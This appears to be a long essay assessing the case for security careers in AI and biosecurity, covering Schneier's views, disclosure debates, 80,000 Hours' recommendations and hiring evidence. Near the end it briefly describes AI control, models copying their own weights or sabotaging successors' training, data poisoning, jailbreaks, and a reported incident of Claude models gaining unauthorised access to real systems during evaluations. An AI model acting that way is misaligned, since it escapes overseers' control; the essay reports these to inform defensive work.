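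Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion may convince an adversary that the idea is valuable. Secrecy can also hinder defenders. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence from public databases, which severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked, which fits Schneier's claim that defenders need open information.

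There are options between publishing everything and telling nobody. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish noted that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher gives almost all the benefit of sharing while avoiding most of the risk. Lewis and colleagues suggested checking who accesses particular information, and not advertising how a discovery could be misused. These options rely on trusted people keeping confidential information safe, so they create some of the work that Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind.

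### Software can be repaired

Computing and biology both involve extremely complex systems that nobody fully understands, and in both fields defenders can learn from someone who demonstrates a weakness. But a software company can repair its product, and nobody can repair the human body in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe explained why publishing software flaws often helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it over the internet. Publication also gives attackers little that they could not have had anyway. They are fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

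None of this is reliable in biology. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and decades of work have produced no vaccine for HIV. Warning people about a threat cannot lead to a defence if none is possible. Physical systems can also be hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe also described a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key. Software is an unusually favourable case for openness, and many physical systems look more like biology.

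Schneier knew about this difference. A month before the interview came out, he and a biologist had published *When Biology Becomes Software* (2019), which said there was not yet a way to "patch" released biological systems or the people susceptible to them. It also listed information hazards from certain DNA sequences among the problems biologists were discussing. In the interview, Schneier said the essay was about well-meaning people who make mistakes. He accepted that malicious use was also a risk and said he saw no way around it. If that is right, it weakens his case for openness, which depends on defenders being able to act on what they learn.

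The programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had then worked in biosecurity for about a year, explained the clash between the two professions in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). Computer security people publish detailed accounts of flaws, often about 90 days after telling the vendor, and build tools that search for more. Kaufman thought this had been very good for computing. But he asked readers to imagine a world in which nobody had seriously attacked computers, so computer security never developed, while driverless cars and surgical robots ran on old, insecure software that nobody remembered how to fix. He argued that introducing today's disclosure habits there would cause a disaster. He thought biology was in roughly this position, since it has no vendor to notify, a specific fix can take years, and a general one may be impossible.

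Kaufman also pointed out that many biologists are even more open than computer security people, because their habits developed when the main threats were natural and could not make use of published research. Zabel and Muehlhauser likewise did not worry much about information hazards from natural outbreaks. But they thought outbreaks caused by people, especially by states, made up much of the risk of a global biological catastrophe.

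### What Esvelt learned from cryptographers

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worked with cryptographers for years on screening DNA orders. In an interview extract reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), he said that cryptographers begin a design by assuming that the adversary is smarter and better resourced than they are, has technology from the future, and has studied the finished defences.

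Biosecurity specialists were still debating whether to require screening. Esvelt understood why they wanted to win that argument first, but he thought they should plan further ahead. If anyone can buy a screening device second-hand and study it at leisure, they may learn to defeat it, and the effort of introducing screening will be wasted.

This is close to Schneier's view that a defence is too fragile if it fails once the enemy understands it. But Esvelt listed as an open question whether to disclose everything that a system screens for, since an attacker could use the list to choose a weapon and to avoid detection. Publishing the method while hiding the list would address both concerns, much as a good cipher stays secure when everybody knows how it works and only the key is secret. SecureDNA, the screening project that Esvelt helped to found, uses cryptography in this way, comparing an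 order with a database of hazards without showing the customer the database or showing the project the customer's sequence.

Esvelt supports the essay's claim that biosecurity needs people with security skills, although his support is not entirely independent, since Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked him for comments on their draft. His example also suggests that biologists can learn some of the necessary mindset by working with experts. He joked that after years of this he had the security mindset of a three-year-old, but he had learned enough to see the flaw in his own field's plans.

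### Security work in biosecurity since 2019

The essay's biological half seems to have led to far less security work than the AI half. Zabel and Muehlhauser partly expected this, since they thought most of the people needed in 2019 would fill AI-related roles. 80,000 Hours' 2025 compilation has 22 extracts about information security, and only Esvelt's is about biology. His work was also closer to the commenter's proposal for securing DNA synthesis than to guarding researchers' files.

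Screening has advanced slowly. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily, but a customer could look for one that did not. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. Because the requirement was a condition of that funding, it did not oblige suppliers to screen orders from private customers. In May 2025, days after the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

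The dispute over secrecy has moved to the data that AI developers use to train biological models. In early 2026, researchers proposed sorting biological data into levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open, and only the small part that would most help someone design a dangerous pathogen would require controlled access.

Schneier had objected to similar ideas in *Securing Medical Research*, published in *Science* in 2012 after the controversy over bird flu research. He argued that computers were not secure enough to protect existing biological data, and he thought neither deleting technical details from papers nor restricting exports would work. If he was right about the computers, controlled access would give a false sense of safety unless security improved. Such a system would need staff to verify users, monitor access and keep intruders out, the kind of work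 Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people to train for.

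## 80,000 Hours and the case: the Schneier interview and the later recommendations

Schneier and Wiblin spent only about five minutes of their interview on secrecy, and longer on whether people should go into information security to prevent global catastrophes. Schneier thought they should go into security, but for other reasons.

### What 80,000 Hours did in 2019

Before Zabel and Muehlhauser published their essay on 20 June 2019, they discussed its reasoning with staff at 80,000 Hours, who were considering researching how people could enter the field. 80,000 Hours also managed a form for readers who wanted to hear about jobs, but said only that it might be able to offer them advice or introductions at some point. The form has since closed.

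In October 2019, Wiblin told Schneier that the essay had prompted him to get in touch. When Wiblin and Harris released the interview on the 25th, Wiblin warned listeners that he disagreed with several of Schneier's views. That year 80,000 Hours publicised the idea and put it to an outside expert, but did not yet recommend the career.

### Worry about the iPhone

Schneier's own priority that year was what he called public interest technology: he wanted people with technical training to work for legislators, journalists and human rights groups. To show the need, he described a US senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg at a televised hearing how Facebook made money, and who apparently didn't expect anyone to laugh at the question. Schneier admitted that this was not yet a viable career, because everyone doing it had found their own way in and earned less than they would in business.

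When Wiblin summarised the essay for him, Schneier agreed with its conclusion at once. He called computer security a great way to improve the world, "primarily because it is infrastructure". People want door locks because they help prevent burglary, not for their own sake. Similarly, everything people hope to get from computers, including AI, depends on keeping attackers from taking over the machines. On this view, an engineer who makes computers harder to attack contributes to all these benefits and doesn't have to guess which will matter most.

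Schneier did not accept the essay's focus on AI and biology. He wanted people to join "not because you're worried about the Terminator, but because you're worried about the iPhone". He read out a passage from his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, arguing that most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with drivers, and most of the risks of robot soldiers already exist in autonomous weapons. He added that the security problems of machine learning already existed in 2019, including model theft, inputs designed to fool a model, and systems that learn discrimination from their data.

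Schneier said phones and laptops are fairly secure because Apple, Google and Microsoft employ engineers who keep patching them, but a cheap router or toaster has no such team and may stay online for decades. Cars would have to check within moments whether messages from thousands of other cars and road signs were genuine, and nobody knew how to do that. Nobody can vouch for every chip, programmer and delivery firm behind an iPhone, so he wanted research into building secure systems from insecure parts. He also wanted paper ballots and automatic audits, because an election has to pick a winner and convince the losers that they lost.

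This is a strong argument. The harms are already happening, and an engineer can find out fairly quickly whether a defence works. The work is worth doing even if the catastrophic forecasts are wrong, and the methods will still be useful if they come true. By contrast, someone who prepares only for the theft of transformative AI has to be right about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Wiblin replied that the stakes of abuse rise as AI systems become more powerful and do more. Schneier conceded that at some point "a difference in degree will be a difference in kind" and said nobody knew where that point was. The concession matters because stealing GPT-2 in June 2019 would have given a thief only a few months' head start on the public release, while someone who stole a system that could do most of an AI laboratory's research would gain far more and would probably be better at stealing. If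 the change comes quickly, people who have been securing household devices may have too little time to prepare for it.

Schneier noted that Apple and Microsoft stop supporting an operating system after roughly five to seven years, so most individual fixes soon become irrelevant. Methods last longer, as do the skills of people who learn them. This supports his advice to enter the field more than it supports choosing any particular job.

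A second disagreement is about recovery. Near the end, Wiblin raised the possibility of weapons that would let a small group kill billions of people. Schneier thought that at first only governments can use such technologies, then a skilled conspiracy can, and eventually anybody can. He thought mass surveillance would help only in the middle stage and would buy a few years at best. He expected people to find a better solution because "there has to be" one. He was optimistic because he thought people eventually do the right thing, even if it takes "a World War or two". Many readers of the 2019 essay would find this unconvincing, since part of their worry about global catastrophes is that humanity may not get to learn from the worst of them.

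### Choosing by interest or by rank

Schneier's career advice was similarly relaxed. "I don't think we need to optimize here," he told Wiblin, because there are so many problems that somebody has to handle the ones you leave alone. He suggested helping an organisation you believe in operate securely, and mentioned Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. When students asked him for the best path, he told them not to use the word "best", because a second-best job that excites you is better than the best job if it makes you miserable. He recommended trying different things and following whatever was interesting.

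80,000 Hours exists largely to answer the question that Schneier told students not to ask. Its article *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research* sets out a process for shortlisting careers and describes five broad categories that should offer nearly every graduate at least one good option. It also names ten "priority paths" that 80,000 Hours staff think let the right person do an especially large amount of good.

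80,000 Hours and Schneier partly agree. 80,000 Hours takes personal fit into account, and Schneier accepted that a security expert could do a lot of good by finding the organisations where security matters most and working there. But they disagree about how much better the best job is than a good one, and about how well anyone can identify the best job in advance.

Suppose an engineer can work for an AI developer, which bores her, or for a human rights group, which excites her. When bored, she achieves 40 per cent of what she could at her best. At her best, she would prevent 20 points of harm a year at the human rights group. At the AI developer, she would prevent 100 if the forecast about AI theft is right and 10 if it is wrong. If she thinks the forecast has a 50 per cent chance of being right, she can expect to prevent 0.4 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 22 points at the AI developer, so she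 should work there. If she thinks the chance is 40 per cent, she can expect to prevent only 18.4 points there, so she should choose the human rights group.

Some of these quantities can be measured. Employers could estimate how much enthusiasm affects performance. Researchers could follow people who entered security around 2019 and compare those who aimed at a supposedly top path with those who had no set plan. The value of preventing a theft that might have led to a catastrophe is much harder to measure, and 80,000 Hours has to rely on judgement for that.

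Evidence about who fills which jobs would also help. Schneier's point that someone must handle the other problems counts against optimising only if people already spread themselves sensibly across those problems. If engineers who follow their interests rarely end up at AI developers or biosecurity groups, those jobs stay empty, and someone who aims for them adds more. This would change if everyone in security took 80,000 Hours' advice, but its readers are a small part of the profession, and plenty of people would still work on securing phones.

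Schneier's explanation of why security fails is another reason to choose an employer carefully. He said the problems he faced were more economic than technical, because companies often don't use the defences they have when somebody else bears the loss. Credit card companies used to charge their customers for fraud, until a US law capped the customer's share at $50. The companies then introduced holograms, real-time checks, and separate envelopes for the card and its PIN. Even a keen security engineer who joined one of them before the law might have achieved very little, because the company had less reason to prevent fraud.

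### From a list of ideas to a priority path, 2020 to 2023

80,000 Hours first suggested information security as a career in *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* (Koehler, 2020), which appeared on the forum on 26 June 2020. The article's ideas came from six advisers, who were asked which careers more people should explore. 80,000 Hours favoured ideas that two advisers suggested, and then spent "a little time" looking into each idea.

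Careers were on this list rather than the main one for different reasons. The staff thought that few people could succeed as public intellectuals, and that research management would typically do less good than the priority paths. They thought information security might be as promising for many people as the priority paths, but they had not spent much time investigating how people in the field could succeed and have a large impact. They summarised the 2019 essay and added that Schneier had "pushed back on the special importance of security for AI and biorisk". *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), the version 80,000 Hours published on its own website in August, has the same entry.

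The entry suggested working on security at a top AI laboratory, or starting in government or at a large technology company and moving later to a more pressing project. It advised students to study computer science and statistics and to enter "capture the flag" competitions, in which people practise breaking into systems. A separate entry recommended formal verification, the kind of mathematical proof used for seL4, the secure operating-system core that Peterson had praised in 2017.

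80,000 Hours published a full career review in December 2022 and cross-posted it to the forum on 16 January 2023. *Information security in high-impact areas* (Bloomfield, 2023) begins with the 2016 US presidential election. Hillary Clinton's campaign chair, John Podesta, received a fake warning that somebody had his email password. A campaign aide told Podesta's staff that the message was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Russian intelligence hackers stole about 60,000 emails and leaked them in the last weeks of the campaign. This example concerns a present-day harm to an election, the sort of harm Schneier worried about, and does not involve advanced AI.

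Bloomfield described security as a support function, which does good mainly by protecting an organisation that does good. The review therefore advised readers to choose their employers carefully. Consultants who test other companies' defences have little choice of clients, so Bloomfield saw that work mainly as a way to build skills. The review advised beginners to spend their first few years somewhere with well-run security, since many high-impact organisations are too small to train them. The employers worth protecting included AI laboratories, biological researchers, grantmakers that handle large payments, and groups trying to reduce international tensions.

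Bloomfield thought security work was less likely to do harm than other technology jobs, but warned that it may achieve nothing. Many organisations have a security team mainly to satisfy regulators and business customers, which often leads to "security theatre", procedures that look protective but change little. Bloomfield said it was not uncommon for security staff to realise that they had little effect on their employer's security. So even someone who takes Schneier's advice and joins an organisation they believe in should find out whether its managers will act on the security team's recommendations.

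In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added information security to its top career recommendations. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gives mostly the same reasons as the 2019 case. Hackers might steal the details of a powerful AI model or instructions for making a "super-virus", and pass them to people more reckless than the developers. 80,000 Hours was more cautious than Zabel and Muehlhauser about AI races. They had written that unmitigated attacks seemed likely to make races worse, while 80,000 Hours called it "plausible" that poor security could contribute to them.

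80,000 Hours also had new support from conversations with many people at key organisations, particularly AI laboratories, who often said that security roles were very important and hard to fill. Many of these organisations wanted recruits who cared about preventing catastrophes. This is good evidence that there were vacancies, but weaker evidence that filling them would do a great deal of good, because most employers would like more applicants and tend to think their own work important. The announcement mentions no attempt to steal an AI model or a dangerous genetic sequence.

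80,000 Hours also mentioned official projections of fast job growth, and said the career had "limited personal downsides" because people who never reached a high-impact organisation would still have marketable skills. The 2019 essay had made the same point, but it also warned that people might not find a directly relevant job, which the short announcement leaves out. The announcement's reading list includes the 2019 essay but not the Schneier interview.

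### The current recommendation: AI security

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. It acknowledged that people with other views about when AGI will arrive, or how dangerous it will be, might disagree. In March of that year, its compilation of podcast extracts included one from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, under a heading about why security "could be the issue on which the future of humanity pivots".

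In April 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed the career review under Bloomfield's title in its website menu, among the AI-focused paths. By June, it listed "AI security" there instead and had moved biosecurity to a separate career path under "Other top paths".

80,000 Hours' *AI security*, as it stood on 21 June 2026, opens with Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced in April that it was delaying the release because the model could find vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The Firefox team then used Mythos to fix more security bugs in a month than in the previous year. 80,000 Hours concedes that people dispute how dangerous the model is, and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders. Schneier might have used the same example, since it concerns holes in software that people already use.

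80,000 Hours labels the career "Recommended for those with security experience", and says it may be the most impactful option for people who have that experience or can gain it quickly. It divides the work into three areas. The first is protecting AI from outside attackers, who might steal a model's weights, tamper with its training data so that it secretly serves them, or copy its abilities by distillation. The second is AI control, which means building safeguards that hold even if the AI system tries to get around them. The third is verification, which means checking that companies and governments obey rules on chips and training runs, for example by using chips that report tampering.

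The 2026 review repeats the original worry about theft by states and the claim that people with the right skills are scarce. Verification, one of several research ideas in the 2019 essay, is now a third of the recommended work. It also changes the argument about races. The 2019 essay argued that theft makes a race worse by putting a rival close behind the leader. The 2026 review argues that two countries may keep racing because neither can confirm that the other has stopped, and that security engineers could help by making it possible to check compliance with a treaty.

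The 2019 essay covered theft by people, and the 80,000 Hours review adds a new concern about controlling AI itself, since a model might copy its own weights elsewhere or sabotage the training of its successor. The review also says that AI systems could not yet launch sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. That judgement soon looked out of date, given the attacks by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited in September.

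The review no longer mentions researchers' files on biological threats. It discusses biology mainly as something terrorists might do with a jailbroken model, one whose safeguards they have bypassed with prompts. It also omits Zabel and Muehlhauser's suggestion that a security engineer might improve an AI laboratory's general behaviour, and the argument that security offers a well-paid fallback, presumably because most of the intended readers already work in the field.

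The three areas closely match a list that Abbey Chaver compiled for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, she picked out four neglected problems after what she called a "relatively shallow" investigation: keeping models confidential and intact, controlling who can use them for dangerous purposes, verifying how computing power is used, and safely getting work out of untrusted AI systems. 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver and Bloomfield in its acknowledgements, so the match is not independent confirmation. As in 2019, the careers charity and the funder drew on some of the same people.

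The biggest change is in who should apply. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote for people who already understood catastrophic risks and might learn security. 80,000 Hours now thinks that teaching a security professional about AI is much easier than teaching security to someone who knows AI, and that there is too little time to do the latter. It lists a focus on catastrophic risks among the things that help, along with the ability to get a security clearance.

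This supports part of what Schneier said in 2019. 80,000 Hours says the work mostly uses the methods and mindset of conventional security, although it also calls for some new techniques. It criticizes early research on AI control for overlooking sandboxing, an established method of running untrusted software in a sealed environment. Someone who went into security in 2019 because they worried about the iPhone, and never thought about AGI, is closer to what 80,000 Hours now wants than someone who spent those years reading about AI risk.

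But the review doesn't support his advice to take any job you find exciting. 80,000 Hours still steers people towards particular problems and employers, and it excludes conventional security work that merely uses AI tools, which it calls useful but not its focus. It also warns that colleagues may have no security background, managers may give little direction, and nobody may use what a recruit builds. It suggests that beginners quickly become expert in one narrow subfield, join a technical AI fellowship or work at a leading research group, and it advises them to start as soon as they can.

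## Were security experts neglected, or could organisations simply hire them?

Zabel and Muehlhauser knew from experience how hard it could be to find a security expert. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy started looking for one to help its grantees full time, and it was still looking when their essay appeared sixteen months later.

### A search that failed

The new recruit would have judged which security measures were feasible and how much each might deter an attacker, helped grantees adopt them, and helped build a field of experts who cared about catastrophic risks. Most security staff protect a single organisation, but this person would have had to work with a funder and several grantees, all with different things to protect.

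Zabel and Muehlhauser gave seven reasons for the hiring failure. Senior people in the field kept telling them it was a seller's market, in which talented experts could choose among jobs running large teams on interesting problems for six- or seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's post was unconventional, so it would bring less prestige and do less for a later career. It also didn't match a recognised job such as security analyst or chief information security officer (CISO), which would put off cautious candidates.

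The remaining reasons came from Open Philanthropy's own position. Its staff knew little about the field, so they struggled to attract candidates and to tell good ones from bad. They were wary of giving a newcomer access to sensitive information and knowledge of where systems were weak. Grantees might also feel obliged to work with anyone their funder hired, even if they had misgivings.

One commenter under the essay ran into a small obstacle to attracting candidates. The form for interested security experts required a Google account to open, and the commenter refused to use one. The commenter expected many other privacy-minded experts to give up at that point too.

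Open Philanthropy had tried a few security consultants as well, and they hadn't met its needs.

It is unclear whether anyone filled the post. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's staff page listed an Information Security Associate who had joined in March 2022, four years after the search began. He had a physics degree and came from a research job at the Federal Reserve Board, and his short biography lists no earlier work in security. In October 2023 a reader of *AMA* (2023), a public question session with Open Philanthropy staff, noticed that the biosecurity team had a vacancy for a "Security Associate / Lead".

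If the 2018 search ended with the associate's hiring, Open Philanthropy had stopped waiting for an established expert and taken on someone with general technical ability who could learn the rest. The essay advised individuals to try roughly this path. But Open Philanthropy may equally have hired him to look after its own systems, a smaller job than advising AI and biosecurity groups on how to resist states.

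Karnofsky later said of the search that he had never seen "such a hiring nightmare", in an interview that 80,000 Hours reprinted in its 2025 compilation. When he asked one security professional to keep an eye out for suitable people, the professional laughed and said that everyone asked for that, and that all the good people already had exciting, very well-paid jobs in which they barely had to work. Karnofsky said the conversation was fairly representative.

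The professional was joking, but the joke implies something slightly different from a shortage. If the good people barely have to work, they could do more, but other employers are keeping them on terms that Open Philanthropy couldn't or wouldn't match.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The case for retraining altruists depends on the claims that skilled security people were scarce everywhere and that people who care about catastrophic risk are more valuable in these jobs than equally skilled people who don't.

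In 2019 there was decent evidence that security experts were scarce in general. Schneier told Wiblin that there were far more security jobs than people to fill them at every level, with hundreds of thousands of vacancies in the United States alone. He also said that companies coped by hiring people with general skills and training them on the job. Such a shortage gives almost anyone with the aptitude a reason to go into security. It doesn't show that the recruits should be altruists, and an employer who wants an expert badly enough can outbid a bank for one.

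Zabel and Muehlhauser expected GCR-focused people to be more willing than similar experts to take these jobs, because they would find them more attractive and mind the drawbacks less. They also expected such people to use different judgement once hired, for instance by concentrating more on state attackers.

The value of an altruist's willingness to work for less is limited by the salary it saves. Suppose a nonprofit would have to pay $600,000 a year to attract an outsider, and an equally skilled altruist will do the job for $200,000. She saves the nonprofit $400,000 a year, but ignoring tax, she could achieve something similar by taking a $600,000 job at a bank and donating $400,000 of her salary, which would let the nonprofit hire the outsider. If the employer is an AI company that pays market rates anyway, her willingness saves it little or nothing.

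An employer may be unable to buy good judgement at any price. If outsiders reliably defend the wrong things, paying them more won't help. The argument for altruists at rich laboratories therefore depends almost entirely on judgement, but the evidence from Open Philanthropy's search is mostly about willingness.

### "Why don't the AI companies just hire the best people?"

Karnofsky said the biggest objection he heard to promoting security work was that security is an existing industry with plenty of experts, whereas everyone accepts that alignment is a strange problem that needs strange people. Wiblin also found it odd that companies would struggle to hire enough people to protect what was probably a couple of gigabytes of data.

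The objection is stronger than either of them made it sound. Open Philanthropy's failed search is weak evidence about whether a leading AI company could hire security experts, because most of the reasons it failed apply to a small funder and not to such a company. A leading AI company can offer prestige, a recognised title, a large team and a lot of money, and its engineers can help assess candidates.

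Even Open Philanthropy may have failed to hire anyone only because the salary it had in mind was too low. The essay doesn't give the salary offered. Open Philanthropy's main donors were billionaires, and a seven-figure salary for one expert would have been small next to its grants.

It is also unclear whether altruists have an advantage against state attackers. Schneier said that hiring was certainly practical, and gave Google as his example. After Chinese hackers and the NSA had broken into it, Google did a great deal of work to keep states out, and he thought it was probably right to consider itself secure against most attacks by nations. If so, its security staff have practical experience of the problem that someone who has spent years reading about AI risk lacks.

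Finally, an organisation may be able to brief an outsider. Bloomfield's 2023 career review claimed that a security worker could have an outsized impact by understanding the employer's cause, because the industry's standard advice serves profit and regulation. A reader of the forum version pointed out that this claim was crucial to the case and found it surprising. The reader asked whether organisations could just tell their contractors which dangers worried them most and how their needs differed from the norm.

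A commenter on the 2019 essay had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it challenging, "but within the normal limits of how challenging hiring always is". They guessed that an organisation could probably find someone to secure even an unusual cloud-computing setup, perhaps for more than $200 an hour.

One of the essay's authors replied that the security officer they had in mind might well outsource that sort of task, but consultants hadn't supplied the thinking that comes before it. This narrows the claim considerably, since Open Philanthropy could hire competent technicians but couldn't find one person to decide what they should do.

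Higher salaries would not have solved all of that problem. They would have attracted more good security experts, but also more people who only seemed good, and an organisation that couldn't tell them apart could still have hired the wrong ones.

### Contractors who missed the point

Bloomfield answered the reader with two examples. In the first, a company with altruistic goals feared that an attack might stop it from achieving its mission, so it hired contractors to help. They wrote the usual kind of security policies, which exist partly to reassure other businesses that it is safe to buy from the company. The policies told staff not to be the reason the company "loses a sale", although sales weren't why the company wanted security. Bloomfield said the company had explained its motives and culture clearly, but he could see why the contractors hadn't taken this in, since companies often pretend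 to care more about a mission than money and rarely do.

In the second example, Bloomfield spoke to the successful CISO of a large technology company about the harm that could follow if an AI start-up's technology leaked. The CISO suggested, among other things, cyber insurance to protect the start-up financially. Bloomfield objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The CISO first replied that nobody could sue the start-up over that anyway, but then agreed. Bloomfield thought the CISO just wasn't used to considering risks beyond the company's own survival, and didn't see the reaction as callous.

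Both stories are believable but slightly weaker than they look. The line about losing a sale was easy to spot, so the company could have sent the draft back. The CISO accepted the point in one conversation, roughly as the reader had suggested would happen if somebody explained it.

The stories are stronger evidence of what outsiders do by default. Bloomfield's underlying argument was that security takes a lot of judgement because it is complex and hard to measure. A security worker makes many small decisions that nobody else in the organisation checks. If she instinctively protects the company from lawsuits and lost sales, a briefing on her first day will correct only some of those decisions. Somebody who already worries about harm to people outside the company needs less supervision, which matters most to employers who don't know enough about security to supervise.

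Bloomfield accepted that contractors work well for technical tasks that need a lot of expertise and little judgement about the mission, such as installing a security product. He added that other professions have this problem too, and recalled a colleague describing how hard it was to outsource financial accounting.

The reader drew a different conclusion from the same examples. If the problem is that experts don't "get it", a consultancy could advise organisations on managing contractors and help induct them without doing the security work itself, and this would need few people. The reader compared security to mental health, which is very important for doing good, but wouldn't advise many people to retrain as psychiatrists for that reason.

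Others in the discussion had reservations. One suggested solving the problem for one or two organisations before trying to serve ten. The same commenter thought each organisation should have one person with responsibility for its security and the power to make decisions, both of which an outside consultant usually lacks.

Wavefront Security, founded in 2023, resembles the consultancy the reader proposed. It sells security services at cost to nonprofits and policy organisations, including some that test AI models for safety and some that work on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $206,464 to subsidise its services to charities. Wavefront does more of the hands-on work than the reader proposed, and much of it is basic, such as setting rules for logins and document access. One small firm can do this for many clients, so demand from nonprofits probably doesn't justify training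 many specialists.

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $139,228 grant for a pilot programme by Effective Altruism Israel to develop security talent. Both grants are small by Open Philanthropy's standards.

### What rich laboratories did

Karnofsky accepted that AI might one day become so important that AI companies could hire all the best security people, but he thought this was still well in the future. By 2026, the leading laboratories had far more money than in 2019, so they are a reasonable test of whether well-funded organisations can simply hire the experts they need.

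Organisations can attract established professionals. Security MEA's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI As CISO* reports that OpenAI hired Stuckey as chief information security officer from the same job at Palantir, a data-analytics company. He was to share the post with Matt Knight, whom OpenAI had recently promoted. In an undated job advertisement, OpenAI also sought a "highly experienced and strategic" leader to secure its data centres. An advertisement shows that a vacancy exists, but not how long it takes to fill or how good the applicants are.

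Some organisations still say that suitable people are scarce, as 80,000 Hours did in June 2026. Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, says that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding", and it includes a vacancy for an AI information security specialist on the team Muehlhauser leads. But the quotation describes the whole catastrophic-risk division, and the specialist would award grants rather than defend computers, so it isn't evidence that AI companies struggle to hire engineers.

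Anthropic provides the most detailed case. In early April 2026 its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

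Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the 150 had moved to security work. That slightly overstates the number who moved to security, since an unknown share worked on reliability or privacy.

Anthropic said that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its Mythos model was now a target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. A supporter of the 2019 case might conclude that even a very rich company couldn't hire enough security experts, but Anthropic didn't say so. Its own engineers could start at once, whereas hiring is slow even when candidates are plentiful, and newcomers have to learn the company's systems before changing them.

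The effort is at least as good evidence for a different conclusion, that capable engineers can do a lot of useful security work without being security specialists. The measures were ordinary ones. The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from the computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. In an older interview, also in the 80,000 Hours compilation, DasSarma had similarly said that Anthropic wanted self-directed people who learned quickly, and that a really strong software engineer could learn the machine learning later.

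Karnofsky's other argument holds up better. He said that an existing company can't add security overnight, so it needs good security people years before the threat arrives. Anthropic could redirect 150 engineers in April because it already had a security team that saw the problem and had enough authority to interrupt product development. A motivated recruit who joined that team early may have contributed more than any of the 150 engineers. However, nothing published shows how much of the team's authority came from people who had entered the field for altruistic reasons.

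Anthropic's effort also had a large gap, as the company wrote that it had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such evaluations. Someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment, leaving it connected to the internet, and Anthropic had been relying largely on that one layer of defence.

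It would have helped here to use an unusual threat model, in which the company's own model is a possible attacker and a partner's test environment is its way out. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped GCR-focused people would bring this sort of judgement. But caring about the right risks evidently doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice a particular vulnerability, since Anthropic probably employs more people who worry about AI catastrophe than almost any other company and still missed this one.

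### What altruistic motivation is worth

Nobody has properly tested the claim about judgement. A proper test would compare security workers of equal skill, some motivated by catastrophic risk and some not, to see whose employers were better protected. The evidence so far consists of Bloomfield's two stories, a funder's difficulties with a few consultants, and one laboratory's account of its own successes and mistakes.

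On that evidence, motivation matters most where the pay is modest, the job is unusual and the employer can't check the work. Open Philanthropy in 2018 and many of its grantees fit this description. Without a motivated expert, such employers may be unable to fill the post. Shared motivation might also ease worries about giving a stranger access to sensitive files, though a spy could easily claim to share it.

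A large AI company doesn't need altruists to fill its security jobs. Altruistic motivation adds little to routine engineering, but it could add much more to decisions about which attackers to plan for. Few positions include a say in those decisions, and companies tend to give them to people with long experience. An altruist with no security experience might need a decade to reach one.

That makes it more attractive to look for motivated people among those who already have the experience. The commenter who in 2019 suggested persuading established experts noticed that many who dismissed effective altruists' worries had a similar fear, that surveillance could help create a totalitarian state nobody could remove. An expert with that fear doesn't need to accept a whole theory of AI risk to see why it would matter if such a state stole a powerful model.

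## The job forecasts and what has happened to demand

In June 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was probably demand for about 3 to 15 people with serious security expertise to work on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75. The higher figure depended on AI projects growing and on cyberattacks against them becoming much more intense and sophisticated.

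These numbers are tiny compared with the size of the profession. (ISC)², which certifies security professionals, estimated in its *Cybersecurity Workforce Study, 2019* that nearly 805,000 people worked in cybersecurity in the United States alone. Seventy-five people are fewer than one in ten thousand of them.

The forecasts are also hard to score. The ten years don't end until June 2029. "More likely than not" could mean a probability of 51 per cent or 95 per cent, and almost any outcome is consistent with a forecast that something is plausible. Zabel and Muehlhauser also wrote about "demand" in one place and "roles" in another, and the two can differ. Open Philanthropy's own vacancy stayed open for at least sixteen months, so there was demand but nobody in the role.

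The forecasts suggest there might be too few jobs for everyone who trained. If the whole world needs 15 such people, one essay on a popular forum could easily send more than that into training, and some would spend years preparing for a job that never opened. Zabel and Muehlhauser answered that the shortage of security workers, which had made their own search difficult, would protect anyone who retrained. Trainees who gained the skills but found no direct role could still have a "highly lucrative career".

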